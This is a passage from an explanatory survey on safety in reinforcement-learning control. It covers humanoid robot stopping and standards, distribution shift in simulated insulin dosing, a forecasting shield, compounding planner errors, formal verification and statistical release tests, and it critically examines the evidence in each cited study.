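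The 2.1 per cent fall rate comes from short runs that together lasted about 8.5 hours. The robot therefore fell about once every 24 minutes, which would mean 20 falls in an eight-hour shift. The test commands were probably more demanding than ordinary factory walking, so a working robot might fall far less often. The researchers then ran the policy on a real G1, which walked, turned and side-stepped in one continuous demonstration. A single successful run shows that the policy can work on hardware, but gives very little evidence of how often it would fail.

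### Stopping a robot that has to balance

An industrial arm has a simple fallback for almost any fault, which is to cut power to its motors so that it comes to rest. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens reference design that does this with two monitored switches. In this design, the switches have an estimated dangerous failure rate of $1.45 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour, or about one failure in 79,000 years of operation.

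If a walking humanoid loses power, it collapses. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compared several ways for a G1 humanoid to fall, and going limp produced the highest accelerations and joint forces. A safe stop for a humanoid therefore means standing still under power, which is possible only while the battery, computer, sensors, motors and balancing policy all work. Ding and colleagues point out that the usual failure figures don't exist for the balancing policy, so nobody can yet certify the whole stop.

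A robot with both feet on the ground can slow down quickly, but one in the middle of a step usually has to put its foot down first. Braking too hard can also tip the robot over.

Ding and colleagues tested a stopping method on a G1 robot that moved small cubes in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone who crosses it, guarded the open side. In one set of tests, they cut the robot's communications in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill all 12 times, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is a good result for a first test, but a robot that fell in one stop out of five would still pass 12 tests in a row about 7 per cent of the time. The robot used its built-in, proprietary walking policy, and Ding and colleagues do not state whether that policy was trained with reinforcement learning.

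Even a successful stop takes up space. An existing standard for placing light curtains sets the minimum distance between the curtain and the hazard as

$$S = K\,T + C$$

where $K$ is a person's approach speed, $T$ is the total stopping time and $C$ allows for how far a person can reach through before the beams detect them. For a walking person, $K$ is 1.6 metres per second. Ding and colleagues estimate a worst-case $T$ of about 1.1 seconds, so $KT$ alone is 1.76 metres, more than the cell's shorter side. If the robot is walking towards the person, the distance has to be larger still.

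A stop can fail even when the robot keeps its balance. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for a G1 humanoid to pick up an object, carry it and put it down, and a second to bring the robot to a standing pose on command. They then simulated the stop from many states sampled during the task. It failed in about 30 per cent of them, typically because the upper body hit something while the legs stayed still. The stopping policy had learned to reach its pose without any information about the surroundings, so a movement that would be safe in open space could swing an arm into a conveyor. Moving the arms to a fixed pose may also make the robot drop what it is carrying.

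Sun and colleagues addressed this by training another network to predict, from the robot's current state, the probability that a stop would succeed. If the prediction falls below a threshold, the robot stops early, while it still can. They tested the predictions on five new recordings from a real G1. The network correctly classified 94.1 per cent of the unsafe states but only 70.0 per cent of the safe ones. If 35 per cent of states are unsafe, as in its training data, it would miss about 21 unsafe states and raise about 195 false alarms per 1,000 states. The labels "safe" and "unsafe" came from simulated stops that started from the recorded states, so the test does not show how often the real robot would have stopped safely.

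A stricter threshold caught more than 99 per cent of unsafe states in simulation but also flagged 38 per cent of the safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that this satisfies the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2, the second of four levels that industry uses to rate safety functions. In a later paper, Ding and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the earlier one, conclude more cautiously that such a monitor does not by itself provide the evidence needed for certification. Their caution seems right, because the share of simulated states that a network classifies correctly is not a rate of dangerous failures in operation, and it can change with the floor. When Sun and colleagues increased the friction in simulation, abrupt stops tripped the robot in new ways, and the share of unsafe states that the network caught fell from 88.8 to 74.7 per cent.

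### What the standards require

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, including safe design, risk reduction and information for users. The changes include clearer requirements for safety functions, two classes of robot, a method for measuring the maximum force of robots in the first class, and cybersecurity, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. Part 2 covers the installation around the robot, including guards and risk assessment, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication.

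These requirements leave out much of what is new about humanoids. A proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, states that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance. Ding and colleagues add that ISO 10218 assumes that a robot becomes safe when it stops or loses power.

A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. It covers industrial mobile robots, with legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It was a working draft in June 2025. A year later, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements could still change before publication. A second part, on installing such robots in a workplace, is to follow.

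The new standard would not have applied to the museum in Xiangyang. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. ISO 10218-1 also excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public (ISO, 2025). For mobile robots outside industry, ISO refers to a separate standard, ISO 13482. A manager who runs robot shows at a Chinese amusement park told 中国新闻周刊 that the business had no common standard and that operators did not know what counted as compliance. His park kept crowds back before large movements and assigned a safety officer to each show, but he said these precautions were entirely voluntary.

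## Why can a policy that was safe in training be unsafe in use?

When a training run ends within its cost limit, the developers know that the policy's average cost was low on the simulated patients, roads or robots they used. In deployment, the patient or the cameras may be different, the policy's mistakes may lead it into unfamiliar situations, and a safeguard used in training may be missing. The limit may also have allowed more harm than its designers realised, or left out a hazard.

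### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between training and deployment conditions. It is most dangerous when it changes something that the right action depends on but the policy cannot observe. Suppose a policy has learned to give 2 units at 200 mg/dL, the right dose for the patient in the earlier overdose example. If another patient's glucose falls by 70 mg/dL per unit instead of 40, the same dose brings it to 60 mg/dL. Both patients start with the same reading and no active insulin, so the policy cannot tell them apart.

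Sensors can also differ between training and use. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) moved published driving models to new vehicles. One network detects other vehicles and estimates their speed by dividing their apparent movement by the time between camera frames. It learned from frames half a second apart, where a position error of 5 cm adds 0.1 metres per second to the estimate. The new vehicle recorded frames a tenth of a second apart, where the same error adds 0.5 metres per second, and parked vehicles appeared to move at a median of 0.41 metres per second.

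Another detector scored 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1 when used with five new cameras, even though it had their correct calibration. Zhu and colleagues raised its score to 0.420 without retraining by correcting for the cameras' optics, height and frame rate. A driving policy that relied on the uncorrected detector would miss many vehicles, even if it had learned to respond to them well.

### Eight algorithms on new patients

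Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how a policy performs on a new patient. Their simulator has ten virtual children, ten adolescents and ten adults, and covers type 1 diabetes with a pump and type 2 with and without one. Every five minutes, the agent receives 14 numbers, including the glucose reading, its trend, the insulin still active from earlier doses, and the time and size of the next planned meal. It does not receive the patient's insulin sensitivity or a longer record of past readings.

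The agent recommends insulin doses and meals, while background insulin stays fixed. The simulator blocks any dose when the sensor glucose reading is below 70 mg/dL, requires a gap between doses and allows at most eight doses a day. Even the policies without a shield therefore have some protection.

Kwon and colleagues tested eight algorithms that enforce a cost limit during training. Several, such as PPO-Lag, adjust a Lagrange multiplier. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) restricts each update to keep the estimated cost within the limit, and CRPO alternates between raising reward and lowering cost. For each type of diabetes and age group, the researchers trained each algorithm on one virtual patient, in one-day episodes, for 5 million steps, or about 48 years of simulated time. They then ran the policies for seven days on the other nine patients in each group.

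Time in range was 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points lower on new patients than on the training patients for seven of the eight algorithms. CPO, for example, dropped from 87.3 to 76.7 per cent. The average drop was 10.4 points, or about two and a half hours a day. A separate risk index, which Kwon and colleagues wanted to keep below 5, was between 3.3 and 4.8 on the training patients and between 5.7 and 6.6 on the new ones. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, had never learned to control glucose, and its time in range was only 37 per cent on the training patients and 39 per cent on the new ones.

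### How much of the gap comes from the test design

Training on one patient almost certainly widened the gap, because the policies were not trained to choose cautious doses that would suit people with different responses to insulin. Kwon and colleagues chose this design to represent a shortage of patient data, but a manufacturer could train on many virtual patients. The study does not show how much of the gap would then remain.

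The training patients may also have been easier to control than the others. The researchers could have checked this by training policies on some of the other patients and comparing each policy's results on its own patient with its results on the rest. PCPO did slightly better on the new patients, which is weak evidence that they were not simply harder to control, but it performed so badly that we can infer little about the other policies from its results.

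The evaluation also combined new patients with longer episodes, which lasted seven days instead of the one day used in training. According to an appendix, the results on the training patients also came from seven-day episodes. If this applies to the main comparison, episode length alone cannot explain the gap. Errors could still build up more over a week in a patient whom the policy handles badly, and the study does not separate that effect from the immediate effect of a wrong dose.

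### A shield that forecasts glucose

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, which works without retraining the policy. At each decision, it takes the following steps:

1. Take the insulin doses that the policy considers most likely and pair each with every available meal size.
2. Forecast glucose over the next two hours for each pair.
3. Flag the pair if the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold.
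4. Lower the probability of the flagged pairs.

The forecasts come from a neural network that combines several learned patterns of glucose change and weights them to fit data from the individual patient. If $\pi(a|s)$ is the policy's probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$, the shield changes it to

$$\pi_{\text{shielded}}(a|s) = \frac{\pi(a|s)\,e^{M(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s)\,e^{M(s,a')}}$$

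where $M$ is zero for an action with no flag and −5, −10 or −15 for a flagged one, depending on the algorithm.

The shield therefore makes dangerous actions less likely but doesn't rule them out. Suppose the policy gives a dangerous dose a probability of 90 per cent and a safe one 10 per cent. A penalty of −5 reduces the dangerous dose's probability to 5.7 per cent. If that probability had started at 99.9 per cent, the same penalty would reduce it only to 87 per cent, while a penalty of −15 would reduce it to 0.03 per cent. If the shield flags every available action, the penalties cancel out and the probabilities don't change.

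When glucose is below 60 mg/dL, a fixed rule steers the policy towards 15 grams of carbohydrate and away from any insulin. Between 60 and 80, the forecast check is off because small forecast errors made the shield repeatedly recommend food. A patient at 78 mg/dL with falling glucose therefore goes without the two-hour forecast check when it would be especially useful. Other rules cover part of this gap. The simulator blocks insulin below 70, and the shield's detailed specification discourages larger doses between 70 and 180, but these rules do not account for insulin that is already active.

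### The safety margin theorem

The threshold of 80 mg/dL is 10 above the level at which low glucose begins. Kwon and colleagues prove that this margin protects the patient if the forecasts are good enough. Let $g_\tau$ be the true glucose at time $\tau$, $\hat g_\tau$ the forecast and $\varepsilon$ the margin. Assume that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than $\varepsilon$ during the two hours. If the shield passes an action without a flag, then with at least that probability

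$$g_\tau \;\ge\; \hat g_\tau - \varepsilon \;\ge\; 80 - 10 \;=\; 70 \text{ mg/dL}$$

throughout the two hours. The theorem does not cover flagged actions, which the policy can still take.

The guarantee is useful only if $\alpha$ is small, and the forecast errors suggest that it is not small for every patient. Kwon and colleagues based the margin on a typical error of 4.4 mg/dL, measured on simulated days that they had kept out of the network's training. On what they call the unseen test set, the average error ranged from 8 to 30 mg/dL and exceeded the margin in five of the nine patient groups. For children with type 1 diabetes, it was three times the margin. These averages include underestimates, which do not matter for the theorem, but when the average error is 30 mg/dL, overestimates of more than 10 mg/dL are probably not rare. The forecasting network may itself suffer from distribution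 shift.

Even when $\alpha$ is small, the risk adds up over time. If $\alpha$ were 0.05 and the errors in separate two-hour periods were independent, the guarantee would allow a 46 per cent chance of at least one low in a day, since $1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 0.46$.

The assumption also has to hold in every situation, so a low average error rate is not enough. Suppose 90 per cent of a bad policy's doses are dangerous, and the forecast wrongly clears 5 per cent of them. Out of 1,000 doses, 45 dangerous ones pass. Even if all 100 safe doses pass, 31 per cent of the doses the shield clears are dangerous.

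### What the shield recovered

The table shows time in range as a percentage. The last column averages the results that Kwon and colleagues report separately for type 1 diabetes and for type 2 with and without a pump.

| Algorithm | Training patients | New patients | With the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | 86.9 |
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | 79.3 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | 79.7 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | 85.3 |
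| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | 86.8 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | 83.7 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8 | 74.4 | 79.1 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | 41.3 |

CPO, CRPO, PPO-Lag and RCPO did about as well with the shield as they had on their training patients. CUP, FOCOPS and TRPO-Lag recovered only part of the loss. The comparison is approximate because the unshielded scores in the shield experiments differ from those in the "New patients" column by up to 2.7 points.

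The largest gains were in type 2 diabetes with a pump, at 14.2 points for PPO-Lag and 13.5 for CPO. In type 1 diabetes, the same algorithms gained 8.1 and 4.7 points. Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6.08 points for type 1, but the eight rows of their table average 4.5. They seem to have left out the two algorithms that became slightly worse, since the six that improved average 6.06.

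Kwon and colleagues repeated the experiment at several levels of compliance to test what happens when patients ignore some recommendations. Even with full compliance, the two best-known algorithms also gained less than in the main tables. CPO gained an average of 3.5 points across the three types of treatment, compared with 7.8 in the main tables, and PPO-Lag gained 5.6, compared with 8.9. When patients followed only half of the recommendations, PPO-Lag still gained 5.0. The shield clearly helps in the simulator, but the main reported gain of 14 points is its best case.

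Some of the benefit may come from better information, because the forecasting network adapts to each new patient using that patient's data, which the policies never received in this form. A policy given the same data might have lost less in the first place.

A simpler shield with fixed glucose thresholds prevented more lows than the forecasting shield. In type 1 diabetes, the rate of low-glucose events with CPO was 12.4 per cent with no shield, 5.5 per cent with the forecasting shield and 1.8 per cent with fixed rules. But the fixed rules raised high-glucose events from 0.3 to 7.1 per cent. They corrected high glucose too strongly, then recommended food when it fell, which caused swings. With PPO-Lag, the fixed rules reduced time in range from 78.7 to 73.2 per cent. Which shield is safer therefore depends partly on how much worse a low is than a high.

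### Errors that compound

Like a policy trained by imitation, a policy trained by reinforcement learning on recordings can make small errors that build up in use, because each error changes what the policy sees next. Zhu and colleagues examined this with SimWAM, one of the planners in the AlpaSim test of Qwen-Drive. They recorded a 13.2 km drive in a city centre and trained the planner to imitate the driver. They then used reinforcement learning to raise a score that rates each complete plan, but in use a car follows only about the first half second of a plan before the planner makes a new one. To test how the planner drove, they ran it in 90 four-second events, with a generative model producing the camera view as the car moved.

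| Training | Score on recordings | Success when executed | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released planner | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Imitation, then reward for the whole plan | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| Imitation, then reward in the generative simulator | 0.779 | 93.0% | 1.5% |
| Imitation, then Human-Anchored Reinforcement Learning | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

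The planner with the best score on recordings performed worst when its plans were executed. One reason is a small error in speed. On fixed camera images, the first segment of its plans was on average 0.70 metres per second faster than the car's current speed. After the car executes that segment, the planner takes the higher speed as input and produces another plan that is too fast. If nothing corrected the error, after seven plans the car would be going 4.9 metres per second (11 mph) too fast and would have travelled about 10 metres too far. The score is barely sensitive to this kind of error, changing by less than 0.001 on average when Zhu and colleagues made the first segment of human drives 1 metre per second faster.

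The speed error probably explains only part of the difference in collisions, because it was already 0.64 metres per second after imitation, when there were fewer collisions, and rose only slightly to 0.70. Imitation also taught the planner a shortcut. In the recordings, the car's current acceleration reveals whether the driver has started to brake, so the planner could learn to slow down because the car was already slowing, regardless of the road ahead. In use, the planner has to start the braking itself. Zhu and colleagues countered this by hiding the acceleration in half of the training samples and adding noise to it in the rest.

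The paper's main remedy, Human-Anchored Reinforcement Learning, keeps the recorded images but updates the car's speed and position according to the planner's decisions. It rewards the planner based on the resulting drive, and also for first segments whose change in speed is within the human range. One practice run takes 0.9 seconds of computing, compared with 17 seconds when a generative model draws the images. The method relies on the car staying close to the recorded path, so it suits only short runs.

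The evidence is limited. Zhu and colleagues executed the plans only in simulation, and they chose half of the 90 events because the released planner had failed on them in the recordings. All the events came from one drive, and the other road users repeated their recorded movements. The increase from 7.8 to 12.2 per cent was from 7 collisions to about 11. On the public NAVSIM recordings, however, rewarding the whole plan slightly improved execution, from 88.3 to 89.6 per cent. A policy that scores better on recordings can therefore drive more safely or more dangerously, and developers have to execute its plans to find out which.

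### Limits that hold only on average

A limit on average cost allows occasional serious harm, such as the 100 minutes of low glucose on one day in 100 in the earlier example. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that earlier work on safety in deep reinforcement learning shows only empirically that requirements are met, and only on average.

The diabetes study shows how much a limit on the average can allow. Kwon and colleagues set it at 100 per one-day episode. For a patient with steady low glucose $g$, their cost per five-minute step is

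$$0.35\left[3\cdot\frac{70-g}{20} + 10\left(\frac{\max(0,\,54-g)}{20}\right)^2\right]$$

At 60 mg/dL, the cost of each step is 0.525. If the total is the sum of these costs, a patient could spend almost 16 hours a day at 60 mg/dL before it reached 100.

The trained policies did far better than the limit required on their training patients, probably because the reward also penalised risky glucose levels. But such a loose limit could not protect new patients. Kwon and colleagues compare training and new patients by clinical measures but do not report the cost on new patients, so the policies may have missed the clinical targets for them while staying within the limit.

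Averages over training runs or groups of patients can also hide poor results. In one table for type 2 diabetes with a pump, RCPO with the shield has an average time in range of 84.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 18.3 points. Two results of 95 per cent and one of about 63 per cent would produce those figures.

### Hazards that the cost leaves out

A policy isn't trained to avoid a danger that neither its reward nor its cost includes. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained agents to dock one simulated spacecraft with another while keeping to a speed limit that falls as the two spacecraft get closer. When the training reward left out the speed limit, agents trained with PPO exceeded it in an average of 132 out of 261 steps per attempt. With a penalty for speeding, they exceeded the limit in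 about 1 step out of 759.

The omission is harder to notice when the measured results look good. The agents in the diabetes study could recommend food as well as insulin, but their cost function depended only on glucose and how fast it was changing. The reward penalty for a 60-gram serving of carbohydrate was only 0.06 plus a small fixed amount. A policy could therefore keep glucose in range by giving extra insulin and balancing it with extra food. The resulting weight gain would be harmful for many people with type 2 diabetes, but time in range would not measure it.

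### Removing a safeguard after training

If a safeguard corrects dangerous actions during training, the policy may never learn to avoid them. Suppose the policy proposes accelerating towards an obstacle and the safeguard brakes instead. The car stays safe and the policy receives a reward. If the algorithm credits that reward to the proposed action, it reinforces accelerating towards the obstacle.

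Hamilton and colleagues tested how often agents come to depend on a safeguard used in training. They trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm and safeguard, then tested each agent 100 times with the safeguard on and off. They call the safeguard run time assurance, an engineering term for a monitor that intervenes to keep a system safe. The table shows success rates for agents trained with PPO and a safeguard that switches to a backup controller when the agent's proposed action would leave the backup unable to continue safely.

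| Task | Penalty for needing the safeguard | Safeguard on | Safeguard off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Balancing a pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes come to depend on a safeguard used in training. Whether they do is partly chance, since agents with the same training set-up but different random starting points behaved differently. Penalizing the agent each time the safeguard steps in makes dependence less likely but does not rule it out.

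An agent can also depend on a safeguard even if its success rate barely falls without it. Another safeguard checks explicit limits on the spacecraft's state. In two dimensions, agents trained without a penalty docked 85 per cent of the time with this safeguard and 83 per cent without it. But the safeguard stepped in on 242 of 349 steps, and without it the agents broke the safety limits on 155 of 230 steps, whereas agents trained with a penalty broke them about once per attempt.

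One fix is to record the action that the safeguard carried out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this for the network that estimates future reward, which would otherwise credit outcomes to actions that never happened, but warns that a policy trained this way may rely on the safeguard. In Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum task, PPO agents trained on the corrected actions lasted all 200 steps with the safeguard but only 65 on average without it. SAC agents showed no such drop.

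A policy can learn to act safely without its safeguard. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) filtered unsafe actions during simulated training and rewarded the policy for proposing safe ones. A Unitree G1 humanoid then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running. Removing the filter avoids the computation and accurate position estimates it needs on the robot, but it also means that nothing checks the policy's actions if conditions differ from those in training.

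Other researchers keep the safety filter in place during both training and deployment. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) argues that a policy should train with the filter because the filter is part of the system the policy will control. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that using the same filter in training and deployment does not reduce long-run performance, provided the filter prevents every violation and restricts the policy no more than necessary. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which studies robots that compete with each other, says it is critical to use the same filter in both phases because the policy learns to avoid needless corrections.

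*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) takes this furthest. Its policy learns only from its task reward, while a separate network, the filter, corrects its actions in both training and use. A simulated humanoid walking near a protected area reached a safety rate of 99.95 per cent and kept 97 per cent of the reward it earned without the filter. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their learned filter only approximates the perfect one their proof requires. Since the policy's reward contains no safety term, an engineer who switched off or replaced the filter would have to test the whole system again.

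## What can be guaranteed about the agent that is deployed?

A test shows how a policy behaved in the situations testers tried, while a guarantee also covers untried situations, as long as its assumptions hold. Engineers can obtain a guarantee before release by analysing the trained network mathematically or by applying a statistical test to recorded data. They can also leave the network unverified and add a shield that checks each action during deployment.

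### Proving what a network can do

Even a pole balancing on a pivot can start in infinitely many positions, so test runs cannot cover them all. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) presents MOSAIC, a method that analyses whole ranges of positions at once. It calculates an upper limit on the probability that a trained policy reaches a failure state within $k$ steps.

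MOSAIC needs the policy, a model that gives the exact next state for every action, and a list of possible faults with their probabilities. In the experiments, each action had a 20 per cent chance of running twice. For a single starting state $s$, the failure probability is

$$F_k(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,F_{k-1}(s')$$

where $P(s,s')$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$. $F$ is 1 in every failure state, and $F_0$ is 0 in every other state. If the pole falls only when the first three actions all run twice, for example, the probability is $0.2^3 = 0.008$.

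To cover infinitely many starting states, MOSAIC groups them into boxes. A box is a range for each variable, such as an angle between 0 and 2 degrees and a speed between 1 and 3 degrees per step. The calculation has five steps:

1. Bound the network's output over the whole box. If the bounds show that the network always chooses the same action there, keep the box. Otherwise, cut it in half and try again.
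2. For each possible fault, calculate a new box that contains every state the action could lead to.
3. Repeat from the new boxes until the calculation reaches $k$ steps or a box overlaps a failure state.
4. Find the highest failure probability that any route through the boxes allows. The true probability cannot be higher.
5. If the result is too high to be useful, split the starting box and repeat.

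The limit can be far above the true probability, because a box usually includes states that the system cannot reach. Suppose the poles start at angles between 0 and 2 degrees, and their speed falls steadily from 3 degrees per step at an angle of 0 to 1 degree per step at an angle of 2. After one step, every pole is at exactly 3 degrees. But the box records only the range of angles and the range of speeds, which together allow any angle from $0+1=1$ to $2+3=5$ degrees. The boxes can grow with every step until one overlaps a failure state that no pole would reach.

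Bacci and Parker trained one policy for a pole on a pivot and another for a pole on a moving cart, each with three layers of 64 neurons. They then calculated upper limits on the probability of failure within seven steps. For the pivot, the calculation took about 50 minutes and used up to 225,000 boxes, and it proved that the probability was zero for part of the starting region. For the cart, it took about 30 minutes and used up to 75,000 boxes, and the upper limit was close to zero for large parts of the region.

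The proof covers only seven steps, while training episodes lasted up to 1,000. In the standard version of the cart task a step is 0.02 seconds, so seven steps take about a seventh of a second. The proof also assumes that the model is exact, that the policy observes the true state and that repeated actions are the only fault.

### How far verification scales

Later work removed some of these limits. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), in 2021 Bacci and colleagues presented the first method for proving that a neural network policy stays in a safe region for unlimited time. A year later, Bacci and Parker extended the approach to policies that choose actions at random. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that a substantial part of recent work calculates which states a system can reach, since nobody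 can check every behaviour of a system with infinitely many states. Early versions enclosed these states in boxes that often grew too large. Newer tools are more accurate and handle more types of network, including some that process images.

Network size is still a major obstacle. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) puts the practical limit at a few hundred neurons, because the calculated ranges become too wide in larger controllers. The small walking policy for the Unitree G1 described earlier has 896 neurons in its hidden layers, and the planning network in Qwen-Drive has about 1.1 billion weights. A direct proof for a network that drives from camera images would also need a mathematical description of every image the cameras might record.

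Nath and colleagues therefore verify a smaller component. A large planner proposes a path, and a separate network of at most 100 neurons steers the robot along it. For each path, they calculate every position the robot could reach from a range of starting points, under disturbances up to a set size. If the robot is certain to avoid the obstacles and reach the goal, they add the path to a library. In use, the robot follows paths from the library, chosen to imitate what the planner would have done whenever that is safe.

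This works for paths hundreds of steps long, partly because the calculation treats many steps as one, so the ranges do not widen separately at each step. Nath and colleagues tested it on systems including a simulated quadcopter and a real wheeled robot. The proof depends on an accurate model of the robot's motion and on knowing where the obstacles are, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into a verified path.

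### A statistical test before release

A statistical test can be applied to a policy without analysing its weights. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, designed algorithms that return a new policy only if data show, with a chosen level of confidence, that it is safe. Otherwise the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays in place. The requirement is

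$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the policy that algorithm $a$ returns, and $g$ measures how much more harm that policy causes than the current one. With $\delta = 0.05$, the algorithm may return a more harmful policy for at most 5 per cent of the data sets it could receive.

The usual version splits the data in two, with one part used to choose a promising policy and the other to test it, because performance estimates tend to be too high when they come from the same data used to select the policy.

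The insulin experiment used a simulated adult with type 1 diabetes. The policy was a formula for the dose before a meal:

$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{glucose} - 108}{CF} + \frac{\text{carbohydrate}}{CR}$$

The dosing formula is far simpler than a deep network because it has only two adjustable numbers, $CF$ and $CR$, but small changes to them still matter. For a patient at 133 mg/dL who is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate, $CF = 12.5$ and $CR = 10$ give 8 units of insulin, while $CF = 10$ and $CR = 8.5$ give about 9.6. In the simulator, the first pair was nearly optimal and the second caused frequent low blood sugar.

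Thomas and colleagues assumed that a doctor had narrowed $CR$ to between 8.5 and 11 and $CF$ to between 10 and 15. Each day, the simulated patient used a random pair from this range. The algorithm considered 27 smaller ranges, each a quarter of the size, and worked as follows:

1. For each smaller range, collect the days whose settings happened to fall inside it.
2. Estimate how much low glucose the range causes, with a margin for chance.
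3. Accept the range only if its pessimistic estimate is no worse than an optimistic estimate for the current policy.
4. Return the accepted range with the best predicted glucose control, or "No Solution Found" if there is none.

The full method also used an approximate model of the patient to reduce the noise in the estimates. The algorithm tests all 27 ranges on the same data, so each comparison has to be stricter. It divides the 5 per cent by 28, which leaves about 0.18 per cent for each estimate.

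Whether a smaller range passes depends partly on the amount of data. Suppose the current settings cause an average of 30 minutes of low glucose a day, with a standard deviation of 30, and the smaller range causes 10, with a standard deviation of 15. After 180 days, 45 of them in the smaller range, the pessimistic estimate for the smaller range is about 17 minutes and the optimistic estimate for the current settings is about 23, so the smaller range passes. After 28 days, seven of them in the smaller range, the same estimates are about 36 and 12, so it fails, even though the averages are the same.

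Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials. The algorithm sometimes returned a new policy after one month of data, and always did so after about 180 days. It never returned a policy that increased low glucose. A comparison algorithm without the test often returned such policies when it had little data, even though its reward penalised low glucose. After roughly 75 days, the comparison algorithm was also safe at least 95 per cent of the time. The algorithm with the test began to return new policies frequently at about the same point, so the extra caution caused little delay.

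Both algorithms increased the time with high glucose, which the test did not cover. In a further experiment, Thomas and colleagues made high glucose the harm being tested, and the algorithm stayed within that limit too.

### What the test assumes

The algorithm calculates its margins with Student's t-test, which assumes that the averages roughly follow a bell curve. That may be a poor assumption for rare, severe events. If a severe low happens on one day in 100, there is an 86 per cent chance that 15 days of data will contain none. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms "quasi-Seldonian" because they rely on assumptions that are reasonable but false. Stricter methods exist, but they often need much more data.

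The test also assumes no distribution shift, such as an illness that changes how the patient responds to insulin. It compares the new policy with the current one, so a policy that passes could still be dangerous if the current one is. The 5 per cent applies to each run of the algorithm, so if a manufacturer ran it once for each of 100,000 users, up to about 5,000 could receive worse settings without breaking the guarantee.

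Collecting data is also risky. The algorithm learns about new settings only because the patient tries different ones, and the doctor's range in the experiment included dangerous pairs of settings.

These estimates would be much harder to make for a deep policy that doses every five minutes. The usual way to judge a new policy from the old one's records is to weight each day by how much more likely the new policy was to choose the same actions. The weight is the product of one ratio per decision, and there are 288 decisions in a day. If each ratio is 1.05, the weight is about 1.3 million, and if each is 0.95, it is less than one millionth, so a few days would dominate the result. Thomas and colleagues avoided this by choosing the settings only once a day.

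### A shield for braking

A shield needs a fallback that is simple enough to analyse, but it doesn't need a proof about the network. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2020) calls a state recoverable if the fallback can keep the system safe from there. The paper's shield allows an action only if the next state is recoverable. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore always has a safe fallback, however bad the policy's proposals are.

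For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the fallback is to brake. The distance it needs is

$$d = v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t_d$ is the delay before the brakes act and $a$ is the deceleration. At 15 metres per second (34 mph), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs $7.5 + 18.75 \approx 26$ metres.

Suppose the shield checks the policy ten times a second and the obstacle is 28 metres away. If the policy proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, the shield blocks the action, because after a tenth of a second the car would have 26.5 metres left but would need 26.9 to stop. The shield would let the car hold its speed, because the car would then need only 26.3 metres to stop. At the next check, the car would have to brake.

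A wet road may allow braking at only 3 metres per second squared, and the car then needs $7.5 + 37.5 = 45$ metres to stop. A shield that still assumed 6 would begin to brake 26.5 metres from the obstacle, and the car would hit it at about 10.5 metres per second (24 mph). The proof is correct, but it applies only to a road with the assumed grip.

### Computing the safe actions

In many tasks, no simple formula gives the safe actions, so a computer has to work them out from a model. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the field, describes the basic method. The computer starts with a list of unsafe states, such as collisions. It then adds every state in which each available action could lead to a state already on the list, and repeats this step until there is nothing left to add. The remaining states are safe, and an action is safe if it always leads to one of them.

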